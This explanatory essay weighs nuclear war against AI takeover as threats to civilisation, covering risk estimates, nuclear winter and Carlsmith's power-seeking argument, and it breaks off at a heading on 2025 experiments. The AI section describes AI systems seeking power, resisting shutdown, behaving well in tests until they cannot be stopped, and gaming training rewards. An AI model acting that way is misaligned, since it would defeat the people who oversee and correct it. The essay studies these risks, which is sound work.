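# Nuclear weapons and AI takeover as threats to civilisation, and how many such threats humanity can survive

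## What counts as a world-ending threat, and as surviving one?

Researchers often name nuclear weapons and advanced artificial intelligence (AI) as technologies that could end human civilisation. The nuclear danger dates from 1945, when the United States exploded the first atomic bombs, while the AI danger is still largely a forecast. Its best-known form is AI takeover, in which AI systems gain lasting control over the world against human wishes, whether or not people die in the process. In *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2020) estimates that humanity is about two hundred thousand years old and argues that it acquired the power to destroy itself only in the last century. If advanced AI could also destroy humanity, two technologies with that power will have appeared within about a hundred years.

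Some people draw a gloomy conclusion from that pair. Their argument has five steps:

1. Nuclear weapons were the first threat to civilisation that humans made themselves.
2. AI takeover may be another, less than a century later.
3. So threats of this kind arrive at some average rate, perhaps two or three per century.
4. Each of them carries some chance that humanity fails to come through.
5. The odds of surviving them all therefore shrink as their number grows.

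If humanity faces enough threats and has, say, a 90% chance of surviving each, its chance of surviving them all approaches zero. The main problem with this argument is that its terms can change meaning from one step to the next. Nuclear weapons may count as a threat because they could wreck civilisation for a time, while humanity "failing" suggests that it has no future at all. It is also unclear what counts as "coming through" a threat, since the nuclear danger has not ended.

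### Mass death, collapse and existential catastrophe

In a mass death, a very large number of people die but organised society continues. Researchers disagree about the threshold. *Extinction of the human species* (Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025), a review of the academic literature, reports one definition of global catastrophe that starts at 10 million deaths or 10 trillion dollars of damage, and another that starts at the deaths of a tenth of the world's population, about 800 million people today. Civilisational collapse is the worldwide breakdown of organised society, from which survivors might or might not recover. An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or the permanent loss of most of what humanity could have become. Ord sorts existential catastrophes into extinction, unrecoverable collapse and unrecoverable dystopia, in which civilisation is intact but permanently stuck in a terrible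 form.

Society can survive an enormous death toll. The 1918 influenza killed between 1% and 5% of the world's population, according to estimates that ÓhÉigeartaigh cites, but states, trade and farming continued.

A collapse may not be permanent. An all-out nuclear war might leave a much smaller population living at subsistence level. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, treats this as an existential catastrophe if advanced technological civilisation never re-emerges. If the survivors' descendants rebuild within a few centuries, the same war with the same number of dead does not meet the definition, and Ord excludes "new dark ages" from his subject for this reason. Showing that a nuclear war could end humanity's prospects, and not only destroy civilisation, therefore requires a separate argument that recovery would fail. In *The Precipice Revisited*, Ord explained that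 he had not rated the danger higher in his book partly because he lacked such an argument. With the arsenals of the time, he knew of no scientific pathway from all-out war to extinction and no solid account of how civilisation would end permanently.

A war could kill billions of people without being an existential catastrophe. In *Existential Risks*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002) gave a nuclear exchange between India and Pakistan as an example of a war that would not be an existential risk, because it would not permanently thwart humanity's potential. Twenty years later, climate modellers estimated that more than 2 billion people could die after such a war, though other teams dispute their results.

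An existential catastrophe can also happen without extinction. Ryan Greenblatt, in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, expects that a takeover by misaligned AI systems (systems whose goals conflict with what people want) would kill large fractions of humanity, but he thinks extinction is unlikely. Someone can therefore predict an AI takeover without predicting that everyone dies, and showing that some people would survive does not show that the takeover would be bearable.

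People living just after a catastrophe cannot be sure whether it is permanent. Greaves imagines an observer shortly after a dictatorship has seized the whole world with AI's help. The regime looks permanent, but the observer cannot be certain that it will not fall. Similarly, people living in the ruins after a war would know that civilisation had collapsed, but could only guess whether the collapse was permanent.

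### A threat and the event it threatens

The word "risk" is also ambiguous. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, distinguishes four uses of it: an unwanted event, the event's cause, its probability, and that probability multiplied by the size of the harm. So "nuclear risk" can mean a war, the arsenals and rivalries that might produce one, the chance of a war, or the expected damage.

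In the five-step argument, "threat" must refer to the cause of a disaster, meaning a technology or situation that gives humanity a real chance of existential catastrophe or civilisational collapse. Nuclear arsenals are a threat, and nuclear war is the event they could cause. This threat has lasted for about eight decades without the event happening. The distinction also affects how threats are counted. In the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, an existing threat nearly led to the event, so the crisis does not count as a second nuclear threat.

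What counts as a threat depends on how likely the catastrophe must be, and on whether we judge that likelihood by what people knew at the time or by what we know now. Before the first atomic test, some scientists on the project worried that the explosion might ignite the Earth's atmosphere. Physicists now know that this was impossible. Bostrom nevertheless calls the test the earliest man-made existential risk, reasoning that people must act on their best estimate at the time. Beard and Bronson (2023) note in *A Brief History of Existential Risk* that scientists quickly dismissed the worry, which weakens the example. Bostrom's rule makes sense for someone deciding whether to detonate the bomb, but it suits a historian counting past dangers less well, because it includes false alarms and so makes threats seem more frequent.

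Even the event itself can be hard to identify in the case of AI. Ord thinks of an existential catastrophe as a single decisive moment, and a sudden takeover by a superintelligent system would fit that description. Kasirzadeh describes another path, in which many smaller harms, such as disinformation, cyberattacks and economic disruption, weaken institutions over years until a modest shock causes an irreversible collapse. People might then disagree for a long time about when the catastrophe began.

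### Two meanings of "survived"

Surviving a threat can mean that the danger is over, or only that the bad event has not happened yet. The fear that a nuclear bomb would ignite the atmosphere is over, because the first test did not ignite it and physics rules it out for every later test.

Humanity has survived nuclear weapons only in the weaker sense. ÓhÉigeartaigh puts the world's stock at about 12,500 warheads, based on a 2023 count, down from a peak of more than 70,000 in the 1980s, but the threat remains. The cosmologist Martin Rees (2003) wrote in *A planet on the brink of oblivion* that nuclear threats "will never leave us". If he is right, survival in the stronger sense is impossible, and any generation can say only that a world-ending nuclear war has not happened so far.

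One episode of the Cuban missile crisis shows how narrow that kind of survival can be. On 27 October 1962, US warships were dropping depth charges as warning shots around a Soviet submarine, whose captain could not tell whether war had begun. He ordered his crew to prepare a nuclear torpedo, and the political officer agreed. According to Ord, the launch also needed the consent of Vasili Arkhipov, the flotilla's commander, who happened to be on board and refused. On any of the other three submarines in the flotilla, the agreement of the captain and political officer would have been enough.

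Humanity has gone some eighty years without a nuclear war between the great powers, but the threat continues, so it cannot yet be counted as survived. The nuclear record therefore provides no completed trial from which to estimate a survival probability per threat, meaning the chance that humanity comes through one threat without an existential catastrophe. For a danger with no end date, that probability has no definite value until someone specifies a period.

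### From yearly to century-long odds

Periods matter because a chance that looks small over one year can be large over a hundred. Suppose that some event has a 1% chance of happening each year. The figure is a round number for the sake of the sum, not an estimate of anything. The chance of getting through one year without the event is 0.99. If the yearly chance never changes and each year is independent of the others, the chance of getting through a century is 0.99 multiplied by itself a hundred times, or about 0.366. The chance of at least one event is whatever remains:

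$$1-(1-0.01)^{100}\approx 1-0.366=0.634$$

A 1% chance each year gives about a 63% chance of at least one event in a century. Adding the hundred yearly chances would overstate this as 100%, because it counts a century with two or three events two or three times. Over five years, roughly one term of office, the risk is a little under 5%, which may help explain why politicians find it easy to tolerate.

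If the event in the calculation is a nuclear war, the 63% is the chance of at least one nuclear war in the century, not the chance of existential catastrophe. That also depends on how likely a given war is to cause one. If one nuclear war in fifty did so, again only for illustration, the yearly chance of existential catastrophe would be 0.02%, and the chance over a century would be about 2%. Both the 63% and the 2% follow from the same assumptions, and a careless writer could report either as "the risk from nuclear weapons this century".

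### How the bomb and AI came to stand side by side

The fear of intelligent machines appeared in print before the fear of nuclear weapons. Beard and Bronson trace the idea that self-improving machines might drive humanity extinct to Samuel Butler's *Darwin Among the Machines* of 1863. They say H. G. Wells's novel *The World Set Free* was arguably the first work to discuss atomic weapons as an existential danger. For decades the two fears were largely unconnected. Alan Turing warned in 1950 that intelligent machines might eventually take control, but governments and the public were alarmed by the hydrogen bomb instead.

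*The Russell-Einstein Manifesto* (1955), signed by the philosopher Bertrand Russell, Albert Einstein and nine other scientists, warned about nuclear weapons but did not discuss a threat from machines. The signatories thought the world might recover within a few centuries if everyone in London, New York and Moscow died. They were more afraid of radioactive dust, which the recent Bikini test had spread much further than expected. Because of it, they warned, a war with hydrogen bombs "might quite possibly put an end to the human race", though they added that no expert claimed the worst was certain.

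Bostrom's paper ranked the ways intelligent life might end suddenly, roughly by how probable he thought them. The deliberate misuse of nanotechnology came first, nuclear holocaust second, the shutdown of a computer simulation in which we might be living third, and badly programmed superintelligence fourth. He offered the order as a basis for discussion, and he thought nuclear war was only a prelude to the threats the twenty-first century would bring.

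Rees argued similarly in 2003 that the twentieth century had brought the bomb and that the hazards of the twenty-first could be worse. AI takeover was not his main example. He worried more about engineered viruses and about lone fanatics with the destructive power that had once belonged to the leaders of superpowers. Discussion of his book of that year, *Our Final Century*, also shows how easily different levels of harm are confused. Tickell's review, *A darker future for our pale blue dot*, quotes Rees as giving "our present civilisation" no better than even odds of lasting to 2100. The Spectator's reviewer (2003) described this as humankind's chance of surviving another hundred years. Tickell's review lists the book's subtitle as "The 50-50 Threat to Humanity's Survival", whereas University of Oxford's *We're All Playing Russian Roulette* gives it as a question about whether civilisation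 will survive. The difference between losing civilisation and losing humanity matters when people compare Rees's one in two with Ord's later figure of one in six. Ord was estimating the chance of an existential catastrophe, so a person could hold both views without contradiction.

In Ord's account, nuclear war and climate change were the risks that first made people aware that humanity could destroy itself, and biotechnology and advanced AI might pose much greater risks in the century ahead.

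A one-sentence statement published on 30 May 2023 brought the pairing of AI and nuclear war to a mass audience. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. They said that reducing the risk of human extinction from AI should be a global priority "alongside other societal-scale risks such as ...". The press release's headline went further and put the extinction risk from AI "on Scale with Nuclear War". The signatories had agreed about priorities, not that the two dangers were equally likely or equally bad. They mentioned extinction only in connection with AI, and called nuclear war a "societal-scale" risk, which could mean anything from mass death upwards.

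## How likely is nuclear war, and could it end civilisation?

The danger nuclear weapons pose to civilisation depends on how likely a war is, how many weapons it would involve, how badly smoke from burning cities would cool the climate, and whether the survivors could rebuild. There is some historical evidence about the likelihood of war, but researchers rely mostly on computer models for the rest, and the models' results differ.

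### The arsenals after New START

Nine states have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) estimates that they had about 12,187 warheads in January 2026. About 9,745 were in military stockpiles for potential use, and about 4,012 of those were deployed with missiles and aircraft. Russia and the United States owned nearly all of the 2,100 to 2,200 warheads on high alert.

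The total number of nuclear warheads is still falling, but only because Russia and the United States are dismantling retired ones. Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, estimate that usable stockpiles grew by roughly 130 warheads in a year, though part of that increase comes from a revised estimate of Russian forces rather than new weapons. China's stockpile grew from around 600 warheads to around 620. Even if it passes 1,000 by 2030, China will have only about a quarter as many as either Russia or the United States.

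The New START treaty limited Russia and the United States, which have the two largest arsenals, to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each, on no more than 700 missiles and bombers. It expired on 5 February 2026. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*, this is the first time since 1972 that no treaty has capped either country's strategic weapons. Vladimir Putin had offered to keep to the limits for another year, without verification. Donald Trump told a reporter that this sounded like a good idea, but apparently never replied to the offer.

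The day after New START expired, the Kremlin said that both sides saw the need for talks as soon as possible (Los Angeles Times, *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed*, 2026). The two countries also agreed to reopen a high-level military channel shut since 2021. But they were not actively negotiating that month (Arms Control Association, *The End of New START and What's Next?*, 2026), and in late September the Kremlin's spokesman was still complaining that talks should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*, 2026).

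On 19 November 2026 the Chinese, Russian and American presidents met in Shenzhen. Their joint text, published in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), reaffirms that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" and promises a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. It sets no timetable and does not mention treaty negotiations, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). China has always refused three-way arms reduction talks because its arsenal is much smaller than the other two countries'. Putin said afterwards that nobody would be forced to comply with the declaration.

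Without the treaty, both countries could load more warheads onto missiles they already have. The Federation of American Scientists calculates that American land-based missiles could carry at most 800 warheads, up from 400, and that submarines could realistically take another 400 to 500. Bombers could take on hundreds of weapons within days or weeks. If both countries loaded as many warheads as they could, their deployed arsenals could nearly double, though the Federation thinks this highly unlikely. It worries more about the loss of information. Inspections stopped in 2020 and data exchanges in 2023, and military planners who cannot see the other side's forces tend to assume the worst. Larger deployed forces would make a war more destructive, and poorer information makes a misjudgement more likely, but nobody can reliably estimate how much either effect changes the yearly odds of war.

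### Three close calls

Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945, but governments have come close, or at least have believed for some minutes that another country had launched a nuclear attack.

The Cuban missile crisis began when the United States discovered Soviet missiles in Cuba and set up a naval blockade. On 27 October 1962, the same day Arkhipov refused to consent to firing the submarine's torpedo, a Soviet missile shot down an American spy plane over Cuba and killed its pilot. President Kennedy's advisers had expected to answer such an attack by bombing the launch site, but he held off. The next day the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to withdraw the missiles. In exchange, Kennedy publicly promised not to invade Cuba and privately agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey. Before they reached this bargain, both leaders had lost control of some of what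 their forces were doing.

On 9 November 1979, a training scenario got into the live warning system at the North American air defence command, and screens there showed a full-scale Soviet missile attack. Fighter aircraft took off. Officers checked the raw data from satellites and radars, found no missiles, and called off the alert within minutes.

On 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system reported one American missile launch and then four more. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, reported it as a false alarm. He reasoned that the United States was unlikely to start a war with only five missiles, and he did not trust the new system. The satellite had detected sunlight reflecting off high clouds. Tegmark (2015) emphasises in *Nuclear War from a Cosmic Perspective* that Petrov departed from protocol. A computer in his place would have passed the alarm on, and some analysts speculate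 that war might have followed.

Some of these incidents are better evidence of danger than others. In 1979 the safeguard worked as intended, because one source of data corrected another. The safeguard in 1983 was the scepticism of one man, Petrov. Even if he had passed the alarm on, his superiors would still have had to decide to launch without radar confirmation, so it is hard to say how close the world came to war. The submarine incident is the most worrying because its outcome seems to have depended on which boat a particular officer was aboard.

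The list is also incomplete. Tegmark mentions close calls that began with power failures, navigation errors, a bomber crash and faulty intelligence. Historians know of such incidents mainly because officials released documents or talked about them, and officials in some countries have done so more freely than in others.

### From close calls to a yearly rate

To estimate the yearly chance of war from near misses, an analyst multiplies how often serious crises happen by the chance that one of them turns into war. Sandberg (2014), in *The five biggest threats to human existence*, assumes one crisis like Cuba every 69 years, which was the time since 1945 when he wrote, and a one-in-three chance that such a crisis goes all the way:

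$$\frac{1}{69}\times\frac{1}{3}=\frac{1}{207}\approx 0.5\%\ \text{per year}$$

If that rate stayed the same for a century, the chance of at least one war would be about 38%.

The calculation is simple, but both of its inputs are weak. The one-in-three figure resembles an estimate attributed to Kennedy, whose adviser Theodore Sorensen wrote that the president put the odds of the Soviets going all the way to war at between one in three and even. That estimate is the impression of a well-placed participant, and nobody can rerun the crisis to check it.

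The estimate of how often crises occur is no more certain, because it is based on a single event. If crises occur at random at a constant average rate, one crisis in 69 years is consistent, at the 95% confidence level, with a true average of about 0.03 to 5.6 crises per 69 years. If the chance that a crisis leads to war is kept at one in three, the yearly chance of war could be anywhere from roughly 0.01% to 2.7%.

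Analysts can get more data by counting lesser crises, but they must then assume a lower chance that each one escalates. In May 2025 India attacked Pakistani air and missile bases that probably had nuclear-related roles, according to SIPRI, and both governments took steps to avoid escalation. Counting this conflict alongside the Cuban missile crisis, with the same one-in-three chance of nuclear war, gives two crises in 81 years and a yearly risk of about 0.8%. Few people would say that the 2025 conflict had a one-in-three chance of becoming nuclear war, so this estimate is too high.

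Sandberg also notes that the history of Soviet-American deterrence contains many other close calls, and he finds it implausible that the chance of nuclear war has been much below one in 1,000 a year. Even at that rate, the chance of a war within a century would be almost 10%.

### What eighty-one years without nuclear war show

Another approach ignores the crises and uses only the fact that there was no nuclear war in the 81 years from 1946 to 2026, counting 2026 as complete. This doesn't show that the chance is zero, so statisticians need a rule for estimating it from a record that contains no events.

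The oldest such rule is Laplace's rule of succession, which the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out in the eighteenth century. If something has happened $s$ times in $n$ trials, the rule gives its chance of happening in the next trial as

$$\frac{s+1}{n+2}$$

Laplace's rule of succession gives a 1/83 chance of nuclear war next year, or about 1.2%, based on 81 years without one. The rule assumes at the outset that every yearly rate from 0% to 100% is equally plausible. Each year without nuclear war makes the high rates less plausible, and 1/83 is the average rate after 81 such years, weighted by plausibility.

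For a longer period, the chance of peace next year is 82/83. If next year is peaceful, there will be 82 clean years behind it, so the chance of peace in the following year is 83/84. Multiplying a hundred such fractions makes nearly everything cancel:

$$\frac{82}{83}\times\frac{83}{84}\times\cdots\times\frac{181}{182}=\frac{82}{182}\approx 0.45$$

The rule therefore gives about a 55% chance of at least one nuclear war in the next hundred years. The calculation above lowers the estimated annual risk after each further year of peace. Compounding 1/83 over a century treats that risk as known, so the result, 70%, is too high by the rule's own logic.

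The estimate depends heavily on the starting assumption, or prior. Treating all possible annual rates as equally likely gives rates above 50% as much weight as rates below it, which is implausible for nuclear war. A common alternative, the Jeffreys prior, puts more of the initial weight near the two extremes. Because the record contains no wars, the weight near zero matters most, and the estimate falls to 0.5/82, or about 0.6%, for next year and to about 33% for the century. We cannot use the record to determine which prior is better, because it contains no wars to test them against.

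| Method | Chance in one year | Chance of at least one war in 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| Sandberg's lower bound, held constant | 0.1% | 10% |
| Sandberg's crisis calculation, held constant | 0.5% | 38% |
| Jeffreys prior, 81 clean years | 0.6% | 33% |
| Laplace's rule, 81 clean years | 1.2% | 55% |

The rows are about different events. The crisis calculation concerns a war between superpowers. The 55% is based on the clean record of no nuclear attacks at all, so it includes a war in which one country uses one small warhead on a battlefield. Most wars in that broader category might not end civilisation.

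The result also depends on the starting date. Starting in 1946 leaves out 1945, the only year in which a country used nuclear weapons in war. If 1945 counts as a year with a nuclear war, Laplace's rule gives 2/84, or 2.4%, twice the previous answer. That year is usually left out because the United States was then the only country with the bomb and had no retaliation to fear. This is a sensible reason, but it depends on a judgement about which past years resemble the future, and Laplace's rule can't be used to make that judgement.

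Under both priors, the unknown rate is also the same every year, whether 1962, 1995 or 2026. Tegmark thinks the yearly chance fell after 1990, when tension between Washington and Moscow subsided, and may have risen again since. He also notes that missiles have become accurate enough to destroy other missiles in their silos, which makes striking first less unattractive than it used to be. A submarine near the coast can hit most silos in 7 to 13 minutes, and short warning times push governments towards launching before they are sure they are under attack. If he is right, the quiet decades after the Cold War are a poor guide to future risk.

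The 81 years without a nuclear war rule out a very high constant annual risk. At 5% a year, the chance of getting through that period without one would have been under 2%. At 1% it would have been 44%, and at 0.1% about 92%. The record is therefore evidence against the claim that nuclear war has been nearly inevitable all along, but it is consistent with an annual risk of either 1% or 0.1%.

### A record that only survivors can read

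People can only study a history they survived, which creates a bias called an observation selection effect. If any nuclear war would kill everyone, anyone looking back would find no nuclear wars since 1945, whether the yearly chance was 0.1% or 5%. The clean record would not help them tell whether the risk had been low or they had been lucky.

In "Anthropic Shadow" (2010), Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom gave that name to the missing part of the record and argued that it leads people to underestimate the risk of the kinds of disaster that leave no observers. If this applies to nuclear war, the past may have been much more dangerous than it looks.

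A nuclear war would have left many survivors, in Argentina or New Zealand for example, who would know it had happened. The size of the selection effect depends on how many there would be. As a rough calculation, suppose there are many alternative histories since 1946, each with a 5% yearly chance of a war that leaves a quarter of the population alive. Under 2% of the histories reach 2026 without a war, but because those histories contain more people, about 6% of everyone alive across all of them sees a clean record. The selection effect is therefore real, but a person who sees a clean record still has good reason to doubt the 5% rate. With a 1% yearly chance, 44% of histories avoid war and 76% of people see a clean record. The effect weakens the evidence against moderate rates much more than it makes very high rates plausible. It would barely matter for a limited war that left most of humanity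 alive.

This calculation gives every observer in every history equal weight, and philosophers disagree about whether that is right. Teruji Thomas, in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024), denies that the shadow biases the historical record at all. One reason to doubt the bias is that a person is more likely to be alive if the world has been safe, so their existence is some evidence of low risk. If that evidence counts, it brings the risk estimate back down.

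Near misses are useful evidence about the risk of nuclear war because survivors can observe them. If humanity had come through a very dangerous period by luck, its archives should contain many incidents that nearly ended badly, and they do contain some. But a world with good safeguards would also have a long list of alarms that somebody caught in time, so how each incident stopped matters more than how many there were.

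### From burning cities to failed harvests

Sandberg estimates that a full-scale war between major powers would kill hundreds of millions of people directly or soon afterwards, but he does not think this alone would make it an existential risk. He sees nuclear winter as the real threat. He thinks the danger of fallout, which the signatories of the 1955 manifesto feared most, is often exaggerated, because fallout can be deadly locally but is a relatively limited problem globally. Cobalt bombs, hypothetical weapons for poisoning the whole world, would be hard and expensive to build.

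Nuclear explosions ignite cities, and if there is enough to burn, the separate fires can merge into a firestorm, in which rising hot air sucks in wind from every side and drives a column of black, sooty smoke upwards. Rain washes soot out of the lower atmosphere in days or weeks, but soot that gets above the weather can stay up for years. Because it is black, the sun heats it and the air around it, which lifts it higher still. It then spreads around the world and blocks sunlight. The ground cools, rainfall declines, and crops fail even in countries that took no part in the war.

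Scientists recognised this danger only in the early 1980s. According to Tegmark, the warning contributed to Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev's decision to begin cutting their arsenals. He describes a 2007 study in which Alan Robock and two colleagues used a NASA climate model with a full ocean to simulate the decade after a war between the United States and Russia. They assumed that the war would put 150 million tonnes of smoke into the upper troposphere, just below the stratosphere. In the simulation, much of the best farmland in the United States, Europe, Russia and China cooled by about 20°C in the first two summers, and parts of Russia cooled by 35°C. About half of the cooling remained a decade later. If this is right, a country that destroyed its enemy would starve even if the enemy never fired back.

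Lili Xia and colleagues (2022), writing in *Nature Food*, estimated how much hunger the cooling after a nuclear war would cause. They ran climate, crop and fishery models for six amounts of soot and calculated how many people each country could feed once its stored food ran out, with no international food trade. In the smallest case, 100 weapons of roughly Hiroshima size would produce 5 million tonnes of soot, and about 255 million people would be without food by the end of the second year. More than 2 billion people could die in the larger India-Pakistan wars and more than 5 billion in a war between the United States and Russia, most of them far from any explosion.

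The death tolls depend on the amount of soot, which Xia's team took as an input. Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory (2018) modelled the fires from a war between India and Pakistan with 100 weapons. When they ran their climate model with the usual assumption of 5 million tonnes of soot high in the atmosphere, they got cooling similar to that in other studies. But their simulated fires produced only about 3.7 million tonnes, and the great majority of it never rose above weather systems. None of the simulations with that soot produced a nuclear winter.

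Robock and others objected that the Los Alamos team had chosen an area with too little to burn, and so had not simulated a real firestorm. Simulations by Benjamin Wagman and colleagues (2020) at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory suggest that this objection is important, because their results depended on how densely fuel was packed. Smoke from sparse fuel stayed low, where rain soon removed it, but dense fuel sent soot into the stratosphere and cooled the planet for about four years. That is serious, though shorter than in the earlier studies. So much of this dispute is about how much combustible material a square kilometre of Karachi or Delhi contains and how much of it would burn under the rubble.

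The evidence from real fires is mixed. Hiroshima had a firestorm, but Nagasaki did not. In 1991 Iraqi troops set fire to hundreds of Kuwaiti oil wells, and the smoke stayed low and had little effect outside the region, contrary to some predictions. In 2017 smoke from Canadian forest fires entered the stratosphere and climbed for weeks as the sun warmed it, much as nuclear winter modellers assume smoke from burning cities would. None of these cases resembles a hundred large modern cities burning at once.

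In a 2025 report, *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War*, a US National Academies committee examined the whole chain from the choice of targets to the effects on society. The committee found large gaps in the data and models, and asked for further research, including systematic comparisons between models. It did not give its own estimate of the death toll. In 2014, Sandberg wrote that the main uncertainty was how the soot would behave, and that there was no good way to estimate it.

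The Los Alamos results are less reassuring than they may seem, because they concern a regional war with small weapons. An American-Russian war would involve many more cities and much larger explosions, so even if only a small fraction of the soot rose high into the atmosphere, the total could be considerable. The 5 billion figure assumes a war with about 4,400 warheads, which is more than all nine nuclear-armed states had deployed in January 2026. The countries at war would have to bring weapons out of storage, or deploy many more beforehand, and most of their targets would have to burn well. The figure is best read as an estimate for a very large war under pessimistic assumptions about soot.

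### Could it end humanity?

If the worst models are right and most people die, the case for extinction is that the survivors would face several problems at once. Sandberg imagines scattered groups that disease or some other threat might wipe out. Tegmark adds hypothermia and armed gangs searching for food in countries whose infrastructure has collapsed. Without working hospitals and fertiliser factories, people might not survive a decade of cold that they might otherwise have lived through.

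But extinction requires all of these groups to die out, including those in the places least affected. The cooling would be uneven because oceans moderate the climate of the Southern Hemisphere, and in Xia's simulations Australia and New Zealand could feed their populations even after the largest war. Those countries would lose imports of fuel, medicines and spare parts, and they might have to deal with refugees or attacks, but they have farms, functioning governments and millions of people. David Denkenberger and Joshua Pearce argue in *Feeding Everyone No Matter What* (2014) that people could also make food with little sunlight, such as by growing mushrooms on dead wood or converting plant fibre into sugar. They may be too optimistic about how well governments would organise this, but it would not have to work everywhere for the species to survive.

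These considerations support Ord's remark that he knew of no scientific pathway from all-out war to extinction. Tegmark sees no basis for claiming that arsenals are small enough to guarantee that most humans would survive, because there is so much uncertainty about the smoke. The two positions are compatible, because hundreds of millions of people could survive even if most humans died.

Even careful comparisons can confuse the risk of nuclear war with the risk of extinction. Sandberg notes that the average mammal species lasts about a million years, which implies a natural extinction rate of about one in a million a year, and he concludes that nuclear war is a far larger risk. But he compares the yearly chance of natural extinction with the yearly chance of a war. At his rate of one war in 207 years, nuclear weapons would be the greater extinction risk only if more than about one such war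 in 5,000 killed everyone. That fraction is small, so his conclusion may well be right. But it depends on how likely a nuclear war is to kill everyone, and the evidence on that is much poorer than the evidence about crises.

Any survivors would still have to rebuild an advanced civilisation, but a small population alone is unlikely to prevent that. If a billion people remained and their population grew by 1% a year, it would return to 8 billion in about 210 years. If only 10 million remained and their population grew by 0.5% a year, it would take over 1,300 years, which is still short compared with the 200,000 years that humans have existed.

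The chance of rebuilding technology is harder to calculate. Survivors would have advantages that the first farmers lacked: domesticated crops and animals, libraries, enormous amounts of refined metal in ruined cities, and the knowledge that things like vaccines and electric motors are possible. Past societies have also recovered from terrible losses, though these precedents are weaker than they first appear. The Black Death killed perhaps a third or more of Europe's people in a few years, and Europe's states and trade continued, but the plague left buildings, fields and the climate intact. No historical disaster has broken every industrial economy at once.

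The main material objection is about energy. Industrial societies grew on coal that people could dig from near the surface with simple tools, and much of the easiest coal has gone. William MacAskill, in *What We Owe the Future* (2022), thinks recovery from a collapse would be likely, but he worries about the loss of accessible coal and treats what remains as a kind of insurance. Survivors without it might use charcoal, water power and salvaged equipment. It is uncertain whether they could then produce cheap steel, cement and fertiliser, since every country that has industrialised so far either burned fossil fuels or bought machines from countries that did.

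## How could AI take over, and how strong is the evidence that it might?

Researchers can estimate the chance of nuclear war from 81 years of crises and false alarms, but AI takeover has no such record, so they break the prediction into steps and estimate the likelihood of each. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) does this in more detail than most. Carlsmith, a philosopher who then worked at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, gives an argument with six premises, which reduce to four steps: some AI systems become able to outcompete people, some of them pursue aims their makers did not intend, people deploy them anyway, and attempts to correct the problem fail.

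### The four steps

Carlsmith considers AI systems with three properties. They outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, military strategy, hacking or persuasion. They make and carry out plans. And their picture of the world is accurate enough to include what they would gain from power over people. They need not be better than humans at everything. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne point out in *AI Survival Stories* that millions of systems of roughly human ability could also be dangerous if they ran much of the economy and many of the weapons.

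Unintended aims can arise because developers do not write a modern system's goals into it directly. They reward behaviour that scores well in training, and a system may learn something else that scores just as well. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, gives several examples, although he rejects the conclusion that others draw from them. One simulated agent, rewarded for having few dry tomatoes in view, learned to put a bucket over its head. Another learned to open chests with keys, but when researchers put it somewhere with plenty of keys, it collected them and ignored the chests.

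These mistakes are harmless in a toy world. They would matter more in a capable planner, because systems with very different goals might all try to get money and computing power and avoid being switched off, which would help with almost any goal. This idea is called instrumental convergence. Carlsmith contrasts this with ordinary accidents such as plane crashes, because a system seeking power would work against anyone who tried to stop it, whereas wreckage does not resist the people clearing it up.

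Carlsmith thinks a developer might deploy such a system without knowing about the problem, because the system behaves well in tests, or might know that something could go wrong and take the chance because the system is profitable. Competition makes this worse, because careful developers fall behind if a safe system costs more or does less than a risky one. It takes only a few reckless developers to put dangerous systems into use.

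In the last step, attempts to correct the problem fail. Carlsmith expects warnings, such as AI systems being caught stealing money or manipulating people on a large scale, and expects governments and companies to respond with recalls, laws and perhaps bans. Such responses have precedents, since nuclear accidents set back nuclear power in several countries and scientists have largely left human cloning alone. People who see AI as a normal technology expect adjustments like these to be enough. Carlsmith is less sure, because capabilities might improve too quickly for anyone to learn from the early failures, or developers might patch each failure without fixing its cause. A system with long-term aims might also behave well for years, until people could no longer stop it.

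### How far would a system go for power?

I think most of the disagreement is about the second step.

Thorstad accepts that power would help with many goals, but he denies that a system would therefore pursue it by any means. He writes that money would help with many of his own goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Slight misalignment is also not enough for a takeover, since a system that cared a little too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned but harmless. The argument works only if systems would be willing to permanently disempower humanity to reach their goals.

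Thorstad also doubts that capable systems will make the mistakes that simple ones make. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagined a machine that is told to cure cancer as fast as possible and gives everyone on Earth tumours so that it can test more drugs. Thorstad presented this plan to GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, and the model refused on the grounds that its purpose would be to reduce suffering.

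A model's answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence of what it would do with real tools and something at stake. Carlsmith's argument also requires only some deployed systems to seek power on a large scale, so it could hold even if most of them turn out to behave ethically. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) argues that the path from misaligned AI to takeover should be taken seriously, partly because a huge amount of power may well bring advantages that a moderate amount does not. Still, Thorstad is right that the toy examples do not show goals going wrong on anything like the scale a takeover requires.

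### What experiments added in 2025

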